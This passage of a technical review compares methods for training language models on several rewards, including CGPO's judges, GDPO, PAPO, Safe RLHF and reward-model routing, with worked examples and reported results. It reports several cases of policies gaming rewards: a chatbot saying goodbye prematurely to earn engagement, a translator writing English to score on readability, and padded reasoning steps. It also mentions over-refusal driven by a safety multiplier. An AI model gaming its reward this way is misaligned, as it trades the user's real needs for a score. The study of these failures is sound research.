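The scores from before reinforcement learning also suggest that most of CRPG's zero-shot gain came from better presentation. The supervised model solved 9% of HumanEval problems zero-shot and 62% four-shot, and the warm-up model solved 15% and 70%. CRPG raised the zero-shot score to 76% but the four-shot score by only one point. Meta's coding judge would encourage better presentation because it fails correct code that is in the wrong format.

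The collapse can still be a case of reward hacking. If the merged reward model gave higher scores to long explanations than to plain code, PPO would have learned to write explanations. The failure also matters in practice, because users rarely supply four worked examples. But if the problem was only format, checking that the answer contained runnable code might have prevented the collapse without any unit tests. The experiment did not include a run with that check alone.

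### Removing the judges

In the most informative ablation, Xu and colleagues repeated the CRPG run without judges and left everything else unchanged. Zero-shot coding scores fell markedly after about 180 steps, much as they had with PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the four-shot coding tests still rose, but by less than with the judges.

This result is stronger evidence than the comparison with PPO because only the judges changed. The run without judges kept the rest of CGPO, including separate reward models, rewards calibrated against baseline answers, and different settings for each task, but these were not enough to prevent the decline.

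The ablation removed all the judges at once, so it does not show which one was responsible. The unit tests are the obvious candidate for coding, but a judge used on another task could also have contributed because every task updates the same weights.

Xu and colleagues report the results of this ablation only for maths and code. They do not report how removing the judges affected chat quality, instruction-following, factuality, safety or false refusals. There is therefore no direct evidence that the language-model judges helped, and those are the judges that a policy can most easily exploit.

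On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, CRPG scored 64% and CRRAFT 66% with the factuality judge, while PPO scored 65% without it. These scores give little sign that the judge improved factuality, but TruthfulQA is a weak test of the judge, which ran only on trivia and science questions with known answers.

### Differences between PPO and CGPO

PPO differed from CGPO in several ways besides having no judges.

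| | PPO | CRPG without judges | CRPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | One, merged | Three | Three |
| Known answers and unit tests | No | No | Yes |
| Reward calibrated against a baseline answer | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Settings tailored to each task | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-shot coding scores | Collapsed | Fell after about 180 steps | Rose |

The most important difference is that CGPO could use the correct answers to the maths problems and the unit tests for the coding exercises, while PPO had the same prompts but only a learned score. PPO's weaker maths results may therefore be due more to the missing information than to the algorithm itself. A fairer baseline would have rewarded PPO for correct answers as well. Verifiable rewards have since become more common, and the maths and coding results now look more like an early example of that approach than evidence for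 combining many kinds of judge.

The experiment also cannot show how much the separate reward models contributed. That would require a CGPO run with the merged reward model, or a PPO run with a separate reward model for each task. This matters most for chat, where CRRAFT's large lead could come from the optimiser, the reward models, the judges or the task settings.

CGPO and PPO may have used different amounts of computation even when they trained for the same number of steps. CGPO can generate several answers to each prompt, but Xu and colleagues do not say how many answers either method generated for each task. They also do not report how much computation the judges used.

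The results come from the last step of each run, which disadvantages PPO if its performance had already peaked. Xu and colleagues measured performance every ten steps, so a developer with the same data could have stopped PPO before its coding scores collapsed, though this would also have cut short any progress on other tasks.

In a further ablation, CRPG did better on every test except GSM8K when it started from the warm-up model rather than the supervised model. Starting from the fully trained DPO baseline gave higher scores at first, but the final results were no better, and several scores declined late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that long DPO training leaves the policy less able to explore. They measured helpfulness in this ablation with a reward model that scored answers to its own training prompts, and they acknowledge that this measure may overfit.

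### Tests that resembled the training

Some of the tests were similar to the policies' training. The chat training prompts included XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Meta also used XSTest in building its false-refusal test. The classifier that counted refusals in that test did nearly the same job as the false-refusal judge used in training. The engagement test used the same predictor that had selected the preferred answers in the training data.

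The maths prompts included the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. This is normal practice, but it means the gains show progress on familiar kinds of problem. The code training prompts came from APPS. The paper's one sample exercise from APPS has a one-sentence task and three short tests, just like its sample from MBPP, so there may have been some overlap between APPS and MBPP too.

PPO trained on the same prompts as CGPO, so familiarity with the prompts cannot by itself explain why CGPO did better. The overlap between training and testing is a bigger problem for the false-refusal and safety results, because the CGPO policies had also trained against classifiers similar to the ones in the tests.

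### Later use at Meta

Meta's next published use of the method kept the separate tasks but apparently dropped the gate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 70B chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, which are hearts that Meta AI users can attach to a message. Eight of the eleven people on this project had also worked on the original paper.

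Han and colleagues used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and the likelihood of a love reaction, each with its own prompts. They set the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight on love reactions. CRRAFT chose the best of four answers to each prompt. They call this setup a variant of the mixture of judges, but they describe no pass/fail judges.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
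|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The figures for love reactions come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. About 0.1% of messages receive a love reaction, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more love reactions per 100,000 messages.

Users often react with a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the policy learned to say goodbye too soon. The version that weighted love reactions most heavily sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

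The reward model had looked reliable before this training. Across ten earlier models, none trained directly on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of love reactions. Meta's 2024 experiment measured engagement with a similar predictor, on which both PPO and CRPG scored 81%. Some of their improvement may have come from similar tricks.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the lower weight. For future work, they suggest counting the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. This would work much like CGPO's gate, but use a reward model's score instead of a judge's verdict. The team, at Meta, found separate tasks and CRRAFT practical in a live product. Their experiment does not replicate the 2024 results, because it has no PPO baseline and does not compare training with and without judges.

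### Replication

No independent replication of the CGPO experiment appears to exist as of October 2026. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) cites the reported gains of 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, although Meta's own results contradict the AlpacaEval-2 figure.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses the abbreviation "CGPO", but for an unrelated method, so its results are not evidence about Meta's method. The 2025 method finds the point in an answer where the policy's confidence is lowest, tries several possible next tokens, and trains on a better and a worse continuation.

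An outside group would find it difficult to replicate the experiment exactly. Xu and colleagues do not give the KL limits, task weights or numbers of answers per prompt, and they used Meta's own safety annotations and a million user interactions with a chatbot. They also describe the engagement data and predictor inconsistently, with a 70-billion-parameter model and 129,692 prompts in the main text but 8 billion parameters and 112,375 prompts in the appendix. They include a "style" judge in their list of tasks without explaining what it checked. A smaller replication with public data could still test the main idea, particularly if it removed one judge at a time.

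### Software support

The AllTrueJudge class in the TRL library combines the judges' verdicts but does not score answers or update the policy. As of version 1.0, it belongs to an experimental module that may change at any time. The other ready-made judges in the documentation compare pairs of answers, so developers have to write the pass/fail checks themselves.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches published methods with TRL's training tools, appears to list no trainer for CGPO. However, TRL's GRPO trainer accepts custom reward functions, so a developer could write CGPO's gate as one. This would not reproduce CGPO's separate optimisers and KL limits for each task.

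## Turning several scores into one training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer with several rewards has to combine them. Most developers add them, but then the reward that varies most between answers tends to dominate, even if it matters least. Putting all the rewards on one scale corrects this but can let a minor goal, such as brevity, outweigh correctness. In recent experiments, researchers generally got better results when they stopped a secondary reward from overriding the main one, or used it only to select training examples.

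### The weighted sum

The simplest method gives each reward a fixed weight and adds the results:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Equal weights do not give the rewards equal influence. Training depends on how rewards differ between answers, so a reward that is nearly the same for every answer has little effect unless its weight is very large.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect for GRPO in *MO-GRPO*. When the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In their simulation, one reward had a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5, so the total had a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, and the correlations were 0.20 and 0.98. A policy would learn almost entirely from the more variable reward. To balance them, a developer would have to weight the less variable reward five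 times as heavily, and the right ratio would change whenever either reward's standard deviation changed during training.

The imbalance can make a policy fail at its task. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one sample, the policy wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

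### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Even with rewards on the same scale, some trade-offs are out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose training could produce one of three policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on brevity, A totals 0.2 + 0.7w, C totals 0.9 − 0.7w and B always totals 0.5. A scores at least 0.55 when w is 0.5 or more, and C scores more than 0.55 when w is lower, so B never has the highest total, although a developer might well prefer it.

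On a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the set of achievable results is not convex. A weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge, so it never picks B. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 also switches the best policy abruptly from C to A.

A policy could in principle behave like A half the time and like C the other half. It would then average 0.55 on both scores and beat B. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the optimisation problem is well behaved when every distribution of answers is available, but not when the policy is a neural network with a limited set of parameters. A mixture would also disappoint a user who wants every answer to be fairly helpful and fairly short. A rule that every answer must score at least 0.4 for brevity would select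 B, because A fails it and B is more helpful than C.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO creates another problem by dividing the total reward by its standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose the policy generates two answers to each of two prompts, and each answer gets one pass/fail reward for correctness and one for format.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Total | GRPO advantage | Each reward normalised first |
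|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Prompt 1, answer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Prompt 2, answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Prompt 2, answer 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +2 |

GRPO gives the answer that passes both checks the same advantage as the answer that passes only one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, fix this by changing the order of the steps. This team, from NVIDIA, is not the one that trained policies against imitations of a stronger judge. Its method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), works as follows:

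1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each answer, with weights if the developer wants them.
3. Rescale the sums across the whole batch.

In the example, the answer that passes both checks gets +2 and the answer that passes one gets +1. If these four answers are the whole batch, the final step turns the advantages into ±1.26 and ±0.63. This keeps advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and without it some of the team's runs failed to converge. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 where the table has 1 and 2, because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

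Ichihara and colleagues had published the same normalisation four months earlier under the name MO-GRPO, without the batch step. They show that K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), whatever their scales. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore does not change the advantage, so developers who want one reward to count for more need to apply the weight after normalising.

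MO-GRPO prevented the collapse in the translation experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated the MO-GRPO policy's Japanese better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO policy's.

A simple language check worked about as well as normalisation on translation into Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese, which cut the share to 1.2%. With the penalty, GRPO's win rate against the original model was 71.5%. MO-GRPO's was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Unlike the penalty, normalisation does not require knowing in advance how the policy will exploit the reward.

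Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on general instructions was less encouraging. It combined a reward model that gave higher scores to long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means the training achieved very little.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

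Normalising each reward gives a small spread the same weight as a large one. In one example from *MO-GRPO*, three answers score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. The plain sum ranks the third answer highest, with a total of 0.95. After normalisation, the totals are −0.30, +0.46 and −0.16, so the second answer ranks highest and the third falls below average. This is an improvement if the gap between 0.13 and 0.05 reflects a real difference in quality, but if the gap is noise in a reward model, normalisation has amplified it.

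Duplicate rewards also keep their extra influence. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them, the formula in *MO-GRPO* gives each duplicate a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third a correlation of 0.45. A developer who adds a second measure of politeness may therefore accidentally double the influence of politeness.

GDPO can also leave answers tied. A summary of *GDPO* for the ICML 2026 conference describes an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one, which GRPO can score identically. If they are the only two answers in the group, GDPO scores them identically too, because the accurate answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for length, the wrong one gets −1 and +1, and both add up to zero.

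Liu and colleagues also discuss three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, GRPO and GDPO both give these answers zero advantages, although the paper says that GDPO's are non-zero. GDPO's normalised scores are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 on the first reward and the opposite on the second, so they cancel. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards when every answer in a group has the same total.

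### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen 2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs. Using GDPO instead of GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the test tasks from 30.2% to 32.8% and its use of the required format from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

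Some of this gain may come from the extra weight that normalising gave to format, since correctness could vary by six points in the plain sum and format by only one. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would have helped to separate this effect from any other benefit of normalising.

Another way to distinguish one pass from two is to subtract the mean but skip the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek did for its V3.2 model. The advantages in the earlier example would then be ±0.5 and ±1. In the tool-calling experiment, this version reached 29.3% correctness, almost as high as ordinary GRPO, but none of its test answers had the right format.

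The maths experiment rewarded answers for being correct and for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages for the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
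| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. Training for shorter answers still made every model less accurate, but the loss was smaller with GDPO. Across all five maths tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. These accuracy results do not fully support the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, although GDPO did produce fewer overlong answers in every case.

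A coding experiment had rewards for passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. When trained on all three, GDPO and GRPO had nearly the same pass rates on four test sets, but GDPO's share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points lower and it produced slightly fewer programs with errors.

### Keeping correctness first

In the maths runs, policies learned brevity more easily than correctness. They reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Normalisation can make this worse when almost every answer passes the easy check, because a rare failure then lies many standard deviations from the mean.

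Of ten example answers to one maths problem, four are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and five are wrong and short. The last two columns of the table show two remedies: a length reward that only correct answers can earn, and a method called PAPO.

| Answer | GRPO, plain sum | GDPO before batch scaling | GRPO, length reward only if correct | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.22 | +1.33 | +1.17 | +1.20 |
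| Correct, too long | −0.82 | −2.00 | +0.11 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, short | −0.82 | −0.67 | −0.95 | −0.92 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones as equally bad. GDPO penalises the correct answer three times as heavily as the wrong ones, because it is the only answer out of ten that breaks the length limit.

Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length worked poorly. With the weight on correctness at 1, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the 7-billion-parameter model's share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

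Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer raised the model's AIME accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. This 4.6-point gain is larger than the 2.9-point difference between GDPO and GRPO without the condition. However, the share of answers exceeding the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The condition also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable. It is a hard gate like the one in CGPO, but a correct answer keeps its full correctness reward, however long it is.

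Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that a gate discards information about the answers that fail. Their alternative from October 2026, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), computes separate advantages for the main and secondary rewards. If both have the same sign, PAPO adds them, with a weight of α on the secondary one. If the signs differ, the combined advantage is

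main × (1 − tanh(α × |secondary| / |main|))

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the bracketed term is always positive. A conflicting secondary reward can shrink the main advantage almost to zero but cannot reverse its sign. For the long correct answer above, the main advantage is +1 and the secondary one is −3. With α at 1, the result is about +0.005, while GDPO's sum is −2.

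PAPO then subtracts the group's mean and rescales, so the table shows −0.20 for this answer. This step can change the sign of an answer's advantage, but an answer with a positive main advantage always stays above one with a negative main advantage.

This guarantee doesn't cover prompts on which every answer is wrong. All the main advantages are then zero and only the secondary reward remains, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. A gate would give all these answers the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Rewarding shorter wrong answers may save computation, but it could also teach the policy to give up early on problems that need long solutions.

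Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on maths with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table gives average percentages over six tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| PPO, plain sum | 43.6 | 76.9 |
| PPO with PAPO | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| GRPO, plain sum | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 |

GDPO was no better than GRPO here, which weakens the case for normalisation as a general remedy. PAPO's lead is large but less certain than the averages suggest, because more than 40% of its lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2024, where 23 points amount to seven problems out of 30. PAPO's 5.4-point lead on MATH-500 is firmer evidence, since it amounts to 27 problems out of 500.

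In a tool-use experiment, PAPO raised GRPO's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% with the same average number of tool calls. GDPO used fewer calls and scored 86.9% overall, although it slightly outperformed PAPO on medium-difficulty tasks. PAPO is too new for other groups to have confirmed these results.

### Limits with adaptive weights

A developer who does not know the right weight may still know how much harm or length is acceptable. Constrained methods take that limit as an input and adjust the weight during training to meet it.

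Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the idea to safety in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a reward model r on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model c on judgments of harm. The policy should

maximise the average of r, subject to the average of c ≤ d

where d is the developer's limit. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for problems with constraints, turns this into a single objective:

average of r − λ × (average of c − d)

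The multiplier λ is the current weight on harm. Training alternates between updating the policy with λ fixed and updating λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose complying with a dangerous request scores 1.0 for helpfulness and has a cost of 1, while refusing scores 0.1 and has a cost of −1. Apart from a shared constant, complying is then worth 1 − λ and refusing 0.1 + λ, so refusing is worth more once λ exceeds 0.45. Nobody has to calculate this threshold, because λ keeps rising as long as the policy does too much harm.

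*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update for the multiplier:

new ln λ = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − d)

Here α is a step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, but the step in log λ is proportional to λ, so a multiplier that has fallen to 0.01 would rise by only 0.05% after the same violation. If the policy became unsafe again, the multiplier could take a long time to respond.

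Both methods estimate the average cost with a moving average over recent answers, which smooths out noise but delays their reaction to changes in cost. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that the weights add up to 1. At λ = 4, helpfulness has a weight of 20% and cost has a weight of 80%.

The approach slightly predates *Safe RLHF*. *BeaverTails*, a safety dataset paper from July 2023, used PPO with an adaptive weight on cost. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same mathematics against reward hacking, with a separate multiplier for each reward model. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, their method used a tanh function to keep each multiplier between −1 and 1. A negative weight can push a reward back down after it overshoots its target. The tanh function made the multipliers slow to adjust, so they stayed high for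 too long after the policy had reached its targets. The later work replaced it with a cut-off at −1 and 1.

*Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai) also adjusts weights during training, but bases them on the progress on each reward so far.

A limit on the average cost does not protect every user. If 5% of answers have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.7, which is below a limit of 0. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), two later methods address this kind of weakness. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

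Safe RLHF is also demanding to run. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the procedure as more complex and unstable than standard RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, but the penalty must be the right size.

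### Oscillation

The instability arises because λ and the policy each change in response to the other. While the policy is unsafe, λ rises. It may be too high by the time the policy becomes safe, so the policy starts to refuse too much. Then λ falls, perhaps too far, and the cycle repeats.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical game. In its smallest version, one player changes x to increase the product xy and the other changes y to reduce it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, they circle this point while moving away from it. Their distance from it grows by about 0.5% at each step and is 64% larger after 100 steps. In games like this, the average position over many steps can still converge, but developers usually release the last policy rather than an average.

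Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next gradient. For the multiplier, it replaces the current gradient with

2 × current gradient − previous gradient

If the policy exceeded the limit by 0.5 at the last step and exceeds it by 0.3 now, the update uses a violation of 0.1, so λ rises more slowly as the violation shrinks. If the violation had grown from 0.3 to 0.5, the update would use 0.7.

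Li and colleagues prove that, with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multipliers, the last policy approaches the best one at a geometric rate. The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that:

- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- the rewards are bounded;
- the starting model gives every allowed answer a probability above zero.

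This result applies when the policy can be any distribution over answers. For a neural network, the theorem needs further assumptions about the network's parameters, and it guarantees only that the policy comes within some distance of the best available policy. That distance depends on errors in estimating the updates.

In a toy problem with one prompt and two possible answers, standard updates kept oscillating while optimistic ones settled on the correct solution. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. Optimistic updates met the safety limit and earned more reward than standard ones.

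The larger experiment is a stress test, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the standard method. They do not show that the standard method would perform worse with carefully chosen step sizes. They used ordinary PPO-style updates for the policy and applied the correction to the multiplier. They scored the final answers with the same models they used in training, so the evaluation could miss reward hacking.

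### Adaptive weights and hard gates

An adaptive multiplier and a gate like CGPO's both replace the search for a good weight, but they ask different things of the developer.

| | Fixed weighted sum | Adaptive multiplier | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | A weight for each reward | A limit for each cost, and how fast the multiplier moves | A pass/fail standard for each judge |
| Standard applies to | Nothing in particular | The average answer | Every answer |
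| Weights can oscillate | No | Yes | No |
| Credit for a near miss | Yes | Yes | No |

The multiplier saves the most tuning when the limit has a clear meaning, such as an average length of 4,000 tokens. A limit on a learned cost is harder to set because the developer has to find out what a score of 0 or 0.5 means in practice. A gate needs no such number if a program can decide whether an answer passes, but a learned judge needs a threshold, which is hard to set for the same reason.

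Early in training, the multiplier has an advantage over a gate because it allows partial credit. If every answer to a dangerous prompt is somewhat harmful, the cost model can still reward the least harmful one, while a gate gives them all zero. Partial credit becomes a weakness later, because an answer's helpfulness can outweigh its harm at any given λ if it is high enough.

The three policies from the earlier example also show how the methods differ. Suppose the developer requires a brevity score of at least 0.4. For every value of λ, either A or C has the highest combined score, so an adaptive multiplier would switch between them and never settle on B, while a gate on individual answers could reach B directly.

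There is little experimental evidence for choosing between the two. Xu and colleagues did not compare CGPO with Safe RLHF, and Li and colleagues compared only different ways of updating the multiplier. Yuan and colleagues tested PAPO against *Safe RLHF-V* on prompts with images, with safety as the main reward, and report that PAPO improved safety while keeping helpfulness high. But PAPO is not a gate, so the result does not show which of the other two is better.

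### Selecting answers instead of adding rewards

An unreliable reward can still be useful if it is never added to the other rewards. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Claude reviewed 2,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and found faulty reasoning in 26% of the correct ones. A check of the final result alone would still reward those answers.

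The obvious fix is to add the average step score to the reward for a correct result. Ye and colleagues tried this and found that the policy's answers grew longer and more repetitive, because extra easy steps raised the average. They then developed a filter called PROF (process consistency filter), which uses the step scores only to decide which answers to train on:

1. Write more answers to each prompt than training needs.
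2. Separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.
3. Keep numbers from each group that are as close to equal as possible.
4. Among the correct answers, keep those with the highest average step scores. Incorrect answers with a single step or too many steps aside, the other group can follow one of two rules: keep a random selection, or keep those with the lowest scores.
5. Train with GRPO, using only the final results as rewards.

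In this ranking, a correct answer loses points if it has only one step or far too many, so padding does not help it pass the filter.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, six of them correct, and training needs four. PROF keeps two correct and two incorrect answers, which get advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. It usually drops correct answers with poor reasoning, so training neither rewards nor penalises them. The remaining correct answers all get the same reward, so the policy can't get a larger one by scoring higher with the process model.

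The table gives average accuracy over five maths tests. PROF's two columns differ in how it selects incorrect answers.

| Starting model | Untrained | Step scores added | GRPO | PROF, random incorrect | PROF, lowest-scoring incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 19.5 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.4 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

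Adding the step scores produced worse results than ignoring them for all three models, and very bad results for Llama. The process model came from the Qwen family, so Llama's answers were probably less like its training data. Llama also did worse than with plain GRPO when PROF used the step scores to select incorrect answers, so a poor measure can still do harm when it is used only for filtering.

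The comparison with added scores has a weakness. Ye and colleagues took the weight of 0.8 from earlier work, and a smaller weight might have done less damage. A conditional reward, which counts the step scores only when the result is correct, would also have been a stronger baseline.

The filter is quite imprecise. When it discarded the lower half of the correct answers, it removed 66% of those with faulty reasoning, compared with about 50% for a random choice. This would reduce the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 26% to about 18%. Even so, random filtering improved only slightly on GRPO, so the step scores evidently contributed something. After training, Claude flagged faulty reasoning in 6% of the PROF policy's correct answers, compared with 8% for GRPO.

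PROF uses extra computation to generate answers that it then discards. To account for this, Ye and colleagues trained GRPO on all 16 answers per prompt, while PROF generated 16 and trained on eight. With the same estimated computation, PROF still gained almost two points more than GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, with the clearest advantage on the hardest problems. A much smaller process model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also worked as a filter. Using it this way, with incorrect answers selected at random, gave 51.0%, compared with 47.5% when Ye and colleagues added its scores to the reward.

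## Choosing a reward model for each prompt

A developer with several reward models can choose one for each prompt instead of adding their scores, which also means calling only one model per prompt. The result then depends on the router, the rule or program that makes the choice. In the most careful test so far, a learned router produced slightly better policies than the best single reward model in its pool. Most of the router's accuracy came from earlier training on human preference data, and little from what it learned during the policy's training.

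### Fixed routing by task

The simplest router is a table that assigns a reward model to each task label. Xu and colleagues used one in CGPO to send requests with harmful intent, for example, to the safety reward model. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) instead uses a small classifier to sort each input into one of five tasks (text creation, role-play, chitchat, factual questions and questions of opinion) and send it to that task's reward model. The classifier stays fixed after its own training.

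Quan also measured how well a reward model trained for one task ranks responses from another task. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with human rankings. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Role-play | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chitchat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
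| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

A reward model for the wrong task did little better than guessing, so giving a prompt the wrong task label would turn most of its training signal into noise. For text creation, a router would have to choose the right specialist about 59% of the time to match the reward model trained on all three tasks. For role-play, almost any router would match that model, because it was so weak on that task.

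The models were small, with 1.8 billion parameters, and over 98% of the data was in Chinese. The results also conflict with those of Malik and colleagues, whose reward models improved on average when they combined two collections of data. Separate reward models may help more when each model is small or when the tasks have less in common.

A wrong label does more harm when two tasks have opposite standards, as when a dangerous request is labelled as general chat. These errors all push the model towards complying, so more training does not average them out.

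A fixed router also lacks a suitable reward model for prompts outside its categories. Quan's data included 709 examples from other tasks, such as maths, code and translation, but the classifier assigns every prompt to one of its five tasks.

### LASER and the bandit problem

Task labels are less useful when the reward models are general-purpose and nobody knows which one suits which prompts. In that case, the router can learn this during training, as in *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024). *LASeR* treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must try each machine often enough to find the best one, without wasting too many turns on the others.

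In their method, LASER, the reward models are the machines. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 prompts and average the policy's internal representations of them into one vector, c.
2. Choose one reward model for the whole batch with LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm.
3. Have the policy write 30 answers to each prompt, score them with the chosen model and form ten pairs per prompt.
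4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
5. Update the router's estimate for the chosen model. A lower training loss counts as a higher payoff.

LinUCB gives each reward model k the score

c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

and chooses the highest. The first term is the predicted payoff. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the model scores more batches like this one. In the simplest case, c is just the number 1 and the bonus after n uses is α/√(1 + n). With α at 1, a model with a predicted payoff of 0.6 after 99 uses scores 0.7. A model with a predicted payoff of 0.4 after three uses scores 0.9, so LinUCB tries it again.

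Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a pool of four open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. Each model in the pool scored an answer by the log probability it gave that answer. The table shows average accuracy on StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K and MMLU.

| How the reward model was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
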